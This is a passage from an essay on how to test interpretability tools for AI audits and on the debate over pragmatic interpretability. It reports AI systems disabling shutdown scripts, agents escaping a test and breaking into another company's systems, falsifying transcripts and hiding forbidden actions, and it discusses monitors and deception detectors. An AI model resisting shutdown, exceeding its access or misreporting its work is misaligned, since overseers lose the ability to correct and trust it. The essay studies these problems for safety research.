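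An expensive interpretability tool should have to beat the repeated audits that could be run without it for the same money, not just a single audit. The difference can be large. Suppose an audit without the tool succeeds 35% of the time, and an audit with it costs three times as much. If the runs were independent, three audits without the tool would include at least one success 1 − 0.65³ ≈ 73% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because real runs on the same model tend to fail together and someone has to recognize which of the three reports is right.

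### Sham tools

People may work differently just because they have been given a tool. Medical researchers control for this by giving some patients a placebo, and *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) argues for doing the same when people evaluate AI systems. It cites research in which people were more satisfied with a social media feed when they had settings for prioritizing its items, even if the settings did nothing.

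The equivalent for an interpretability tool is a sham version whose output looks right but contains no useful information about the case. In a study of electricity forecasts, Lukassen and colleagues gave language-model judges a real explanation, a sham one that didn't match the forecast, or none. Both kinds of explanation made the judges more confident, but neither changed accuracy. Without the sham explanations, the researchers might have attributed the extra confidence to the content of the real ones.

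Comparing useful explanations with empty ones can also reveal a benefit that satisfaction ratings miss. In a chess experiment from *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people practiced puzzles with an AI's guidance and then took a test without it. Those who received empty explanations did well in practice but badly on the test, while those who received useful explanations kept or improved their scores. Both groups were about equally satisfied. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that very few studies of explanations include an empty one for comparison.

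*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) is the most relevant example for audits. A small language model wrote reports on 60 passages from AI policies and had to cite evidence for its findings. In one condition, the evidence came from SAEs and other white-box tools applied to a second model as it read the passage. In the sham condition, the evidence had the same format but came from a different passage.

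The auditor cited the sham evidence almost as often as the real evidence, at 9.7 citations per report compared with 10.1. In 39 of the 60 sham reports, human reviewers rated the findings largely correct and the use of evidence seriously wrong. Only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. The auditor could get the findings right by reading the passage and then attach irrelevant internal evidence to them. A reader who saw only the finished report might have credited the white-box tools with the correct findings.

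Yoo also found that reports were rated more useful when the auditor had both white-box evidence and ordinary notes on the passage than when it had only the notes (4.92 against 4.68 out of 5). With both, reports were rated higher in 17 cases, lower in three and the same in the rest, which is unlikely to be chance. But the combined package had about seven times as many items as the notes, and no condition combined the notes with sham evidence, so the gain may have come from the extra material rather than from information about the model's internals.

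For the activation oracle, researchers could show auditors its answers about a different model, in the same format and at the same length. Suppose the success rate is 35% with no oracle, 30% with the sham and 38% with the real one:

uplift = 38 − 35 = 3 points

effect of the information = 38 − 30 = 8 points

effect of having a tool at all = 30 − 35 = −5 points

The developer's decision depends on the 3 points. The other two figures show that the oracle's answers are informative but that using it takes attention away from better methods, so its designers might gain more by shortening the output than by making it more accurate. A sham works only if users can't recognize it, so researchers should ask them afterward which version they think they had. They should also use shams only in auditing games, because in a real audit a sham could cause auditors to miss a dangerous fault.

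### Graders, targets and unseen cases

Graders who know which reports came from the tool may favor them, so every mention of features, activations or tools should be removed before grading. Yoo's reviewers wrote their own answers before they saw any reports, so that a persuasive report couldn't change their idea of the right answer. The reviewers could not be fully blind to the kind of evidence each report used, because they also had to judge whether the report misused it.

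The target models should differ in their faults and in how they acquired them, but the faults should be equally visible in behavior. Some targets should have no planted fault, so that researchers can measure false accusations. The investigators should vary too. People can't audit the same target afresh a second time, as AI agents can. Researchers can instead give each person the tool for a random half of the targets and have other people audit those same targets without it.

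The final test should use targets that nobody used to develop the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for development, but their overall results include those 12. The SAE got its best result on one of them, the model that was skeptical of AI regulation. The white-box tools' only clear average gain came in a class where six of the 14 models were development models. The tools did worse than chat alone in the two classes with no development models. This is probably mainly because the models in those two classes had stronger training against confessing, but tuning the tools on the development models may also have contributed. The researchers published results for every model, so anyone can recalculate the averages without the 12.

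A trial should also report harm. In another experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, explanations appeared to make the judges worse at noticing forecasts based on corrupted inputs, apparently because the prose made strange inputs sound reasonable. A trial that measured only average accuracy on ordinary forecasts would have missed this. Medicine has a checklist for trials in which the same groups receive both treatments, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*. Researchers who follow it state where readers can find the registered plan, the data and the code, and weigh benefits against harms. Trials of interpretability tools could adopt most of the checklist unchanged and also report the cost of building and running the tool.

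### How many runs a test needs

Suppose auditors succeed 35% of the time without the oracle, and the developer would adopt it if it raised this to 45%. For independent runs, Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a standard formula for the number needed in each arm, meaning with the tool and without it:

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₁ − P₂)²

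P₁ and P₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For success rates of 35% and 45%, m is about 373.

AuditBench seems to have far more than enough, with 56 models and 16 runs on each, or 896 runs per tool. But runs on the same model are not independent, because some faults are easy to find every time and others almost never. The correlation ρ between runs on the same model measures this. With n runs per model, researchers must divide the number of runs by the design effect:

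design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

If ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, so the 896 runs are equivalent to about 105 independent ones. The smallest rise that a comparison of two separate sets of 56 models could reliably detect would then be about 19 percentage points, from 35% to 54%. To detect a smaller rise, the researchers would need more models, because more runs per model would add little. Four runs per model would be equivalent to about 90 independent runs, and no number of runs on 56 models could be equivalent to more than 112.

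The value of 0.5 is an assumption. It corresponds to true success rates that vary between models with a standard deviation of about 34 points. That spread is large but plausible for AuditBench, because success varied widely between behaviors.

Testing both arms on the same models recovers much of the lost power. If a fault is easy to find both with and without the tool, its easiness cancels out when researchers subtract one success rate from the other. Let η be the correlation between a run with the tool and a run without it on the same model. With n runs per model in each arm, the design effect becomes

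1 + (n − 1)ρ − nη

The table shows what 896 runs per arm are worth when ρ = 0.5.

| η | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs per arm | Smallest rise from 35% reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (different models in each arm) | 8.5 | 105 | 19 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 242 | 12 points |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 427 | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,792 | 5 points |

The last row applies if the tool raises the success rate by the same amount on every model. If it helps on some models and hurts on others, η is lower and pairing recovers less. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested a way to give feedback to coding models, using 36 tasks with 13 repeats each. Even after pairing, the design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, and the smallest difference in correctness the trial could reliably detect ranged from 3 to 21 points, depending on the model.

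The analysis itself can be simple. Researchers calculate the difference dⱼ between the two success rates for each of K models and average these differences. As *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparing two language models on the same questions, the standard error comes from the differences themselves:

standard error = √(variance of dⱼ / K)

If the 56 differences average 10 points with a standard deviation of 30, the standard error is 4 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 18. That interval may be too narrow for AuditBench because its 56 models share 14 behaviors, and a tool that suits one behavior may help on all four models that have it. Researchers who want to generalize to new behaviors should average the four differences for each behavior and treat each average as one case. If those 14 averages had a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval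 would run from about −4 to 24, and the apparent benefit could be due to chance.

Such mistakes seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a supposed 95% interval contains the true value only about two thirds of the time.

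Testing many tools also makes it more likely that a useless one will appear to work. If 12 useless tools each have a 5% chance of appearing to work, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. Software such as *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across all the comparisons researchers make, including those they might not have reported. Under Holm's method, a common correction, the best of 12 tools must reach a significance level of about 0.4% instead of 5%, which raises the number of independent runs needed from 373 to about 650 per arm.

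A non-significant result doesn't show that a tool is useless. To show that, a study has to establish that every plausible effect is too small to matter. Lukassen and colleagues treated a change in accuracy of roughly 5 points or less as practically zero, and required 95% of the probability to fall in that range. Only 35% fell there when they compared judges who had the explanation and all the supporting data with judges who had neither. Their study found no benefit but was too small to rule one out.

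### Testing whether a score predicts results

Testing the score claim requires a different design, because researchers have to compare many tools with one another rather than one tool with none. They score each tool, measure its results on a task, and calculate a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ between the scores and the results. With six tools, τ is significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings disagree on at most one of the 15 pairs. Researchers need roughly 40 independent tools for an 80% chance of detecting a true τ of 0.3, which is about what the study of 90 SAEs found. Twenty versions of one design count as fewer than 20 independent tools, just as 16 runs on one model count as fewer than 16 independent runs.

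The score and the result should come from separate data and different judges. If the same language model writes a feature's description, grades it and judges the steering, its mistakes can create a correlation or hide one. Noise in the results also lowers the measured correlation. If the true correlation between score and usefulness is 0.6, but half of the variation in the measured results is noise, the expected measured correlation is 0.6 × √0.5 ≈ 0.42. Researchers can estimate the noise by measuring each tool's results twice, on separate sets of cases.

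Researchers must also hold fixed anything that could affect both the score and the result, such as the underlying language model, the layer and the amount of training. Some of these factors are hard to compare across methods. A steering strength of 5 may have a small effect in one method and an overwhelming effect in another. Bhalla and colleagues therefore compared methods by how far each edit moved the model's activations from their original values, and measured both how often the edit worked and how coherent the text remained. Otherwise, a method could appear better just because the researchers applied it more strongly.

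Even a strong correlation may fail on other tasks. The most practical test is to let the score make a choice. Researchers pick the highest-scoring tool before they see any results on a new task, and then compute

value of choosing by score = result of the chosen tool − average result of all the tools

If this is close to zero over many new tasks, developers gain almost nothing by using the score to choose a tool. If they plan to improve tools by raising the score, optimizing for it may weaken its link to results (Goodhart's law). Researchers should test this directly by training versions of one tool with higher and lower scores and comparing their results.

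### Four published frameworks

Four works from 2026 propose general standards for interpretability research. Three of them share an author, Fazl Barez, so any agreement among those three is not fully independent.

Orgad and colleagues judge research by its concreteness, which is how precisely it says what someone should do with a finding, and its validation, which is how well anyone has tested whether doing so helps. A method that changes a model's outputs should beat prompting or fine-tuning, work across models and random seeds, and leave unrelated abilities intact. A method meant for users should improve their work.

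The survey by Barez and colleagues evaluates the explanation more directly, on five dimensions:

- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of changing it.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behavior the explanation covers.
- **Stability:** whether the finding survives changes in random seeds, settings and wording.
- **Causal validity:** whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behavior.
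- **Human interpretability:** whether people can understand and use the explanation.

The last dimension includes debugging utility, which is the uplift in people's chance of fixing a model's error when they have the explanation.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires choosing a gender for the doctor. Suppose one neuron causes the system to choose the masculine form, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or just "man". Both readings fit the training data and could be reproducible, but they predict different activations for a sentence about a female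 doctor. Testing the neuron on such a sentence can therefore show which reading is right, while more examples from the training data could not.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose TRUST, a five-tier scale for judging interpretation methods. A method should first be accurate and relevant to its task, then hold up under expert review, give stable and unambiguous results, and work on dozens of varied tasks. At the top tier, it must lead to a new prediction or action that succeeds in the real world. They recommend that experts review findings blind, with false ones mixed in. In their main example, heart specialists reviewed gene interactions found by iterative random forests, mixed with random and middle-ranked ones. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five findings tested.

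| Framework | Main comparison | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Prompting, fine-tuning and other standard methods | Better results in realistic settings |
| Barez and colleagues | Random directions, single neurons, probes | Good results on all five dimensions |
| Lee and colleagues | Rival interpretations of the same finding | Correct predictions under new conditions |
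| Sanchez and Yu | Expert knowledge and false findings | New predictions confirmed by experiment |

The frameworks differ most in their choice of baseline. Barez and colleagues criticize researchers for often leaving out behavioral methods, but the baselines they suggest in their protocol all use the model's internals. An SAE could outperform all of them and still do worse than a written instruction. Orgad and colleagues' rule is better for testing the tool claim.

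They also differ on whether anyone has to understand the result. Google's probe for cyberattack requests, which takes little compute, does well by Orgad and colleagues' standards but would do poorly on human interpretability because it outputs only a number. An SAE that led an auditor to a real fault would also count as a success for Orgad and colleagues, even if a second SAE trained on the same model had different features. Lee and colleagues say SAEs fail on reproducibility, and find that none of the four families of methods they examine meets all three of their standards.

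TRUST requires the strongest final evidence but the least comparison with alternatives. Confirming four of five findings is impressive, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The result would count as uplift only if a simpler way of choosing gene interactions did worse in the same laboratory. A method can also do better on the top tier than on the tiers below it. Sanchez and Yu rate one method, which predicts what activates regions of the brain, as robust on the top tier but only partial on the four below. Yu helped develop all four methods they grade, so researchers with no stake in the methods should repeat the grading.

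None of the four requires a sham tool in tests of how well people work, or equal tuning effort across methods. A method could satisfy any of them even if part of its success came from extra attention from its developers.

### When nobody has an answer key

In a real audit, researchers can't calculate a success rate because nobody knows which faults exist. They can still see whether different methods agree, make changes whose effects they know, and check predictions later.

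Agreement between methods is useful only if they tend to make different mistakes. If two methods each produce a false finding 10% of the time, both will be wrong together 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they make the same errors. Shared errors are a particular worry with tools that describe activations in words. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which such tools often reconstructed the prompt from the activations and guessed an explanation from it. Two of these tools might therefore agree only because both recovered the same prompt. A useful check is to ask a language model for an explanation based on the prompt alone. If it gives the same answer, the tools' agreement is poor evidence about the internals of the model being studied.

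Evaluators can also estimate how many faults remain from the overlap between independent auditors' findings. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one team finds 20 faults, a second team finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different faults, so about five remain. This assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious faults and miss the well-hidden ones, so the estimate is usually too low. If a team with a new tool finds faults that no other team finds, and later tests confirm them, that is direct evidence of uplift.

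An auditor can check whether a tool's readings are trustworthy by testing it on changes whose effects are already known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a method that compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and also includes changes known to have an effect. An auditor could do the same with a tool meant to detect deception. Its readings should stay the same when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, and should rise on a copy of the model trained to deceive. A tool that fails either test is unreliable for this purpose. Even a tool that passes both may miss deception that arises without deliberate training, since behavior that was trained in deliberately can leave clearer traces.

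Karvonen and colleagues used this approach to build an answer key for ordinary behavior by editing prompts and measuring what changed. It works for causes that someone can edit, but testing a suspected cause in the training data would require retraining the model, and a model's long-term goals may not show up in any practical experiment.

Checking predictions later takes longest but depends least on the researchers' assumptions. Before release, auditors with and without the tool could each record specific predictions, such as "the model will delete files without permission in at least 1% of long coding tasks", with a probability for each. After some months of use, the developer would calculate each group's Brier score:

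Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

Each prediction's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Both groups have to predict the same events, or one could get a better score by choosing easier ones.

Predictions of faults are hard to test because a responsible developer will repair a predicted fault before release, and the prediction will then appear wrong. If the fault appears in tests, the developer can solve this by keeping an unrepaired copy of the model and testing that. If it appears only in real use, the developer can record which predictions led to repairs and score the rest, but these will mostly concern less serious faults.

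## Should interpretability research be judged by practical results?

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both began with the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering neural networks by working out what the parts do and how they combine. Both have since moved toward a more pragmatic approach, picking a safety problem and judging methods by whether they help with it. Critics think this change favors shallow tools over research that could lead to a breakthrough.

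### DeepMind's case for practical tests

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained DeepMind's change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They want artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to turn out well. They think AGI may come fairly soon and that the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, so methods that work now have a fair chance of working on those systems. Someone who expects AGI to come late, or to look very different, has less reason to accept their conclusion.

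Nanda and colleagues also consider complete reverse-engineering a distant prospect. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, the most ambitious vision of interpretability is "probably dead". In 2025, Anthropic reported that its circuit method captured only a fraction of Claude's computation even on short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours per 50 words, 5,000 words of reasoning would take 300 hours, even if the effort grew only in proportion to length. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behavior, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They attribute interpretability's successes to the legible part.

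Another of their premises is that researchers easily fool themselves about progress. The team spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations, but in hindsight could not say what a lower reconstruction error meant or how low it had to be. They learned far more by trying SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where simpler probes outperformed them.

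They therefore want each project to have a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. If the goal is to catch a future model that schemes against its developers, the proxy task might be an auditing game. To check a proxy task, researchers should ask whether success on it would convince them that they had come closer to the goal. Lower reconstruction error fails this check. A correct prediction of an intervention's effect can pass it, so research aimed at understanding can still qualify.

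Researchers may also begin by following their curiosity, but only for a fixed period. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working. Researchers who have no proxy task by the end of the period should extend it at most once.

### Simple methods first

Nanda and colleagues advise starting with the methods that take the least effort, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. Their example is an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems in a computer terminal. According to its instructions, asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, but Gemini could disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did so, even when the prompt included the words "please let us shut you down".

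The team read Gemini's reasoning and found that what looked like resistance to human control was confusion about two instructions it couldn't follow together: finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Once they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. The team didn't need access to the model's activations to find this. Confusion doesn't explain every model's behavior, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. Reading a model's reasoning also works only if the model writes down the parts that matter.

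The team's main example of success is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Auditors steered the model away from recognizing tests, and it then took some misaligned actions. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) stresses that simple steering worked better in this audit than more complex methods. It reports that steering revealed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%, close to the highest rate the auditors found.

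The audit supports testing findings by their use, but it gives little reason to choose research that way. Nanda and colleagues report that Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. His team explores an interesting question freely until it understands it, and often finds a use for the insight afterward. Nanda and colleagues consider the team unusually successful at this and doubt that many of their readers should work with so few restrictions.

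### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had also shifted its priorities over the past year. The team had mainly pursued a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behavior.

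Lindsey's main reason is that Claude and other AI systems have already carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers therefore need to find out why and explain it to the public. They also need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

Lindsey also worries that reading what models write will become a weaker safeguard as they do more of their reasoning silently, which Claude Mythos 5.2 can already do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, independently supports this worry. The institute tracks the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor, and many of them are weakening, some faster than it had anticipated.

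But better monitoring doesn't always require access to a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that outside investigators had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those they evaluated. Yet OpenAI reported that its existing monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

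Both teams still support basic research. Anthropic's team continues to study how models think and how they generalize from their training. DeepMind's team wants ambitious reverse-engineering to remain one approach among many, and still values SAEs for discovering things nobody was looking for. It would also welcome a highly complex method that did better on an important proxy task. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field should do.

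### Discoveries that nobody planned

In a comment on the DeepMind post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before developing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Ngo considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than much other AI safety research, but he still sees it as part of a drift toward modest improvements that could never solve misalignment.

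Potts makes a similar point with fields that people once considered irrelevant: theoretical physics before the atomic bomb, number theory before modern encryption, information theory before digital communication, and neural networks until recently. These examples are a good reason not to dismiss a field outright. But they don't show how often obscure research becomes useful, because the list leaves out the fields that stayed obscure. Number theory was also studied for centuries before it was used in encryption, and research that takes that long won't help someone who expects AGI soon.

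The DeepMind team credits Rohin Shah with reaching many of its conclusions first. Shah replied to Ngo that many people think modest improvements can reduce the risk substantially, and that the vast majority of progress comes from such improvements. Another commenter said that open-ended curiosity was also a main driver of the AI progress that now worries people.

Nanda and colleagues concede that basic science may occasionally have very large benefits that their approach would miss, but their claim is about what the next researcher should do. They expect the field to do too much curiosity-driven work because many researchers enjoy it most. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 full-time staff worked on the pragmatic program, while Wiblin says the field has hundreds of researchers. That fits their view, although such counts depend heavily on who is included.

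Whether short trials would lead researchers to drop breakthroughs depends on how well early results predict later ones. Suppose one idea in 100 is a breakthrough worth 200 units, and the rest are worth nothing. Researchers who spend a year on every idea gain an average of 2 units per year of work. If they instead spend two weeks on each idea and continue for the rest of the year with only the ten that look best, the total work falls from 100 years to about 13.5.

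| Chance that the breakthrough is among the ten | Expected gain from 100 ideas | Gain per year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (early results tell them nothing) | 20 | 1.5 |
| 13.5% | 27 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 60 | 4.5 |

Early results therefore need to predict success only slightly better than chance for the short trials to be worthwhile. But the calculation assumes that researchers have plenty of other ideas to try with the time they save. If good ideas are scarce, a 70% chance of dropping the breakthrough is a serious drawback, and Ngo's objection is much stronger.

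### When a proxy task drifts from the goal

Success on a proxy task can also stop tracking progress toward the real goal, as Nanda and colleagues warn. They describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but fail to detect strategic deception. If 90 of 100 lies in the test come with a written admission, but only 40 of 100 do in real use, the detector will catch 90% of lies in the test and 40% in use. If the next model writes down less of its reasoning and only 10 of its 100 lies come with an admission, the detector will catch 10% in use, while its score on the old test stays at 90%.

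They recommend that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own proxies, by asking what a good score would leave out and by testing on different data, and replace any that no longer track the goal. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle who should make these checks, how often, or how they would notice a failure when the goal concerns models that don't exist yet.

Researchers can sometimes build a future difficulty into the task. For example, people may be unable to judge a superhuman model's outputs. To imitate this, Nanda and colleagues suggest barring researchers from reading a current model's outputs and letting them only show those outputs to a weaker model. How useful such a task is depends on how well researchers have guessed the future difficulty. The choice of proxy matters a great deal even with current models. When Szablewski and colleagues planted the same behavior in different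 ways, the tools' success varied widely between models that behaved alike.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues instead that practical tests crowd out understanding, because interpretability tools compete with black-box methods that avoid the extra work of dealing with a model's internals. A method that teaches researchers something about a model but performs worse than prompting will be dropped, leaving only research that improves a score. The post's main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It cites Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who admit that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that an NLA may describe things the activation doesn't contain. The post argues that NLAs could therefore fail both as a way to understand models and as a safety tool, and that researchers should commit to one aim or the other.

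The worry that judging research by practical results will crowd out work aimed at understanding is reasonable, since beating a baseline is easier to defend than a claim to have learned something. But the verdict on NLAs is too harsh, because they helped an auditing agent that had no training data to search, although they added nothing to predictions of ordinary behavior. Researchers can also pursue both aims, because a proxy task can test a prediction that follows from an explanation even if the explanation has no immediate use.

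### Understanding as evidence

Some people value understanding even when it produces no measurable improvement. Potts compares AI research without scientific theories to epidemiology without genetics. He also argues, against skeptics who think models are too complicated to explain, that neural networks should be easier to study than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. However, the history of medicine also supports judging research by practical results, since doctors had effective treatments long before anyone could explain how a cell works.

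Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that the opacity of AI systems makes it harder to judge whether they are, or may someday be, sentient and deserving of rights. Understanding how these systems work could matter a great deal for that question even if it didn't improve any safety score.

Interpretability has a more immediate use as evidence in a safety argument, the case a developer makes that a model is safe to release. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) argues that we need such evidence whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is high or low. But he also quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

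A calculation shows why. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is deceptive, and has a tool that flags 40% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. Then

chance of deception if flagged = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 47%

chance of deception if not flagged = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 7%

A warning greatly raises the estimated chance that the model is deceptive, but a clean result barely lowers it. If the tool flagged 95% of deceptive models, a clean result would reduce the chance to about 0.6%, which would be a good reason for confidence. The developer therefore has to know how often the tool misses deception before relying on a clean result. Practical tests such as auditing games are the obvious way to estimate that rate, so this use of understanding still depends on them.

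Potts similarly would rely on massive adversarial testing of a model's behavior in the near term if his livelihood depended on assessing its risk. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioral tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise.

### What would change minds

Much of the disagreement is about how soon understanding will produce practical results. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field has been far too pessimistic. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Now at the interpretability company Goodfire, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations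 separately. He blames the earlier results on weak tools, flaws in the design of an early vision model and a misreading of the best-known examples.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his figures depend on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap offer some support for it, finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it.

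Even if nearly every neuron has a readable job, researchers may be unable to predict what all the neurons will do together. Pragmatists should change their minds if someone can use neurons to predict unfamiliar behavior better than a careful reader of the transcript. So far the practical results are modest. Neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but they helped Shone and Dunlap show how most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. If readable neurons still give no advantage in prediction after a few years of work, supporters of the ambitious program should expect a longer wait. Cammarata proposes using AI agents to run experiments on a large scale, which could shorten that wait.

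Investigations of real incidents could also help test how well proxy tasks track their goals. Researchers could rank tools by their results in auditing games, then rank them again by how often they find the cause of a real incident, as later confirmed by retraining or other experiments. Critics should trust proxy tasks more if the two rankings agree, but if they differ, pragmatists are choosing their tools by the wrong tests. To test whether short trials are a good way to judge projects, researchers could check what the projects behind the findings they now consider most important had produced after two weeks.

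Evidence can't settle how people should spend their limited time. Suppose one project is certain to reduce a 10% risk of catastrophe to 9.5%, and another has a 5% chance of eliminating the risk and a 95% chance of achieving nothing. Either one leaves an overall risk of 9.5%. Shah's argument suggests that a field can do a lot of good with projects of the first kind. Ngo fears that researchers who take on only those projects will forget that the second kind is possible.

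Some researchers don't accept safety as the standard. Potts wants the field to diversify away from AI safety, partly because interpretability is also opening up research in linguistics and cognitive science. A poor record in safety audits wouldn't give researchers with those interests a reason to stop.
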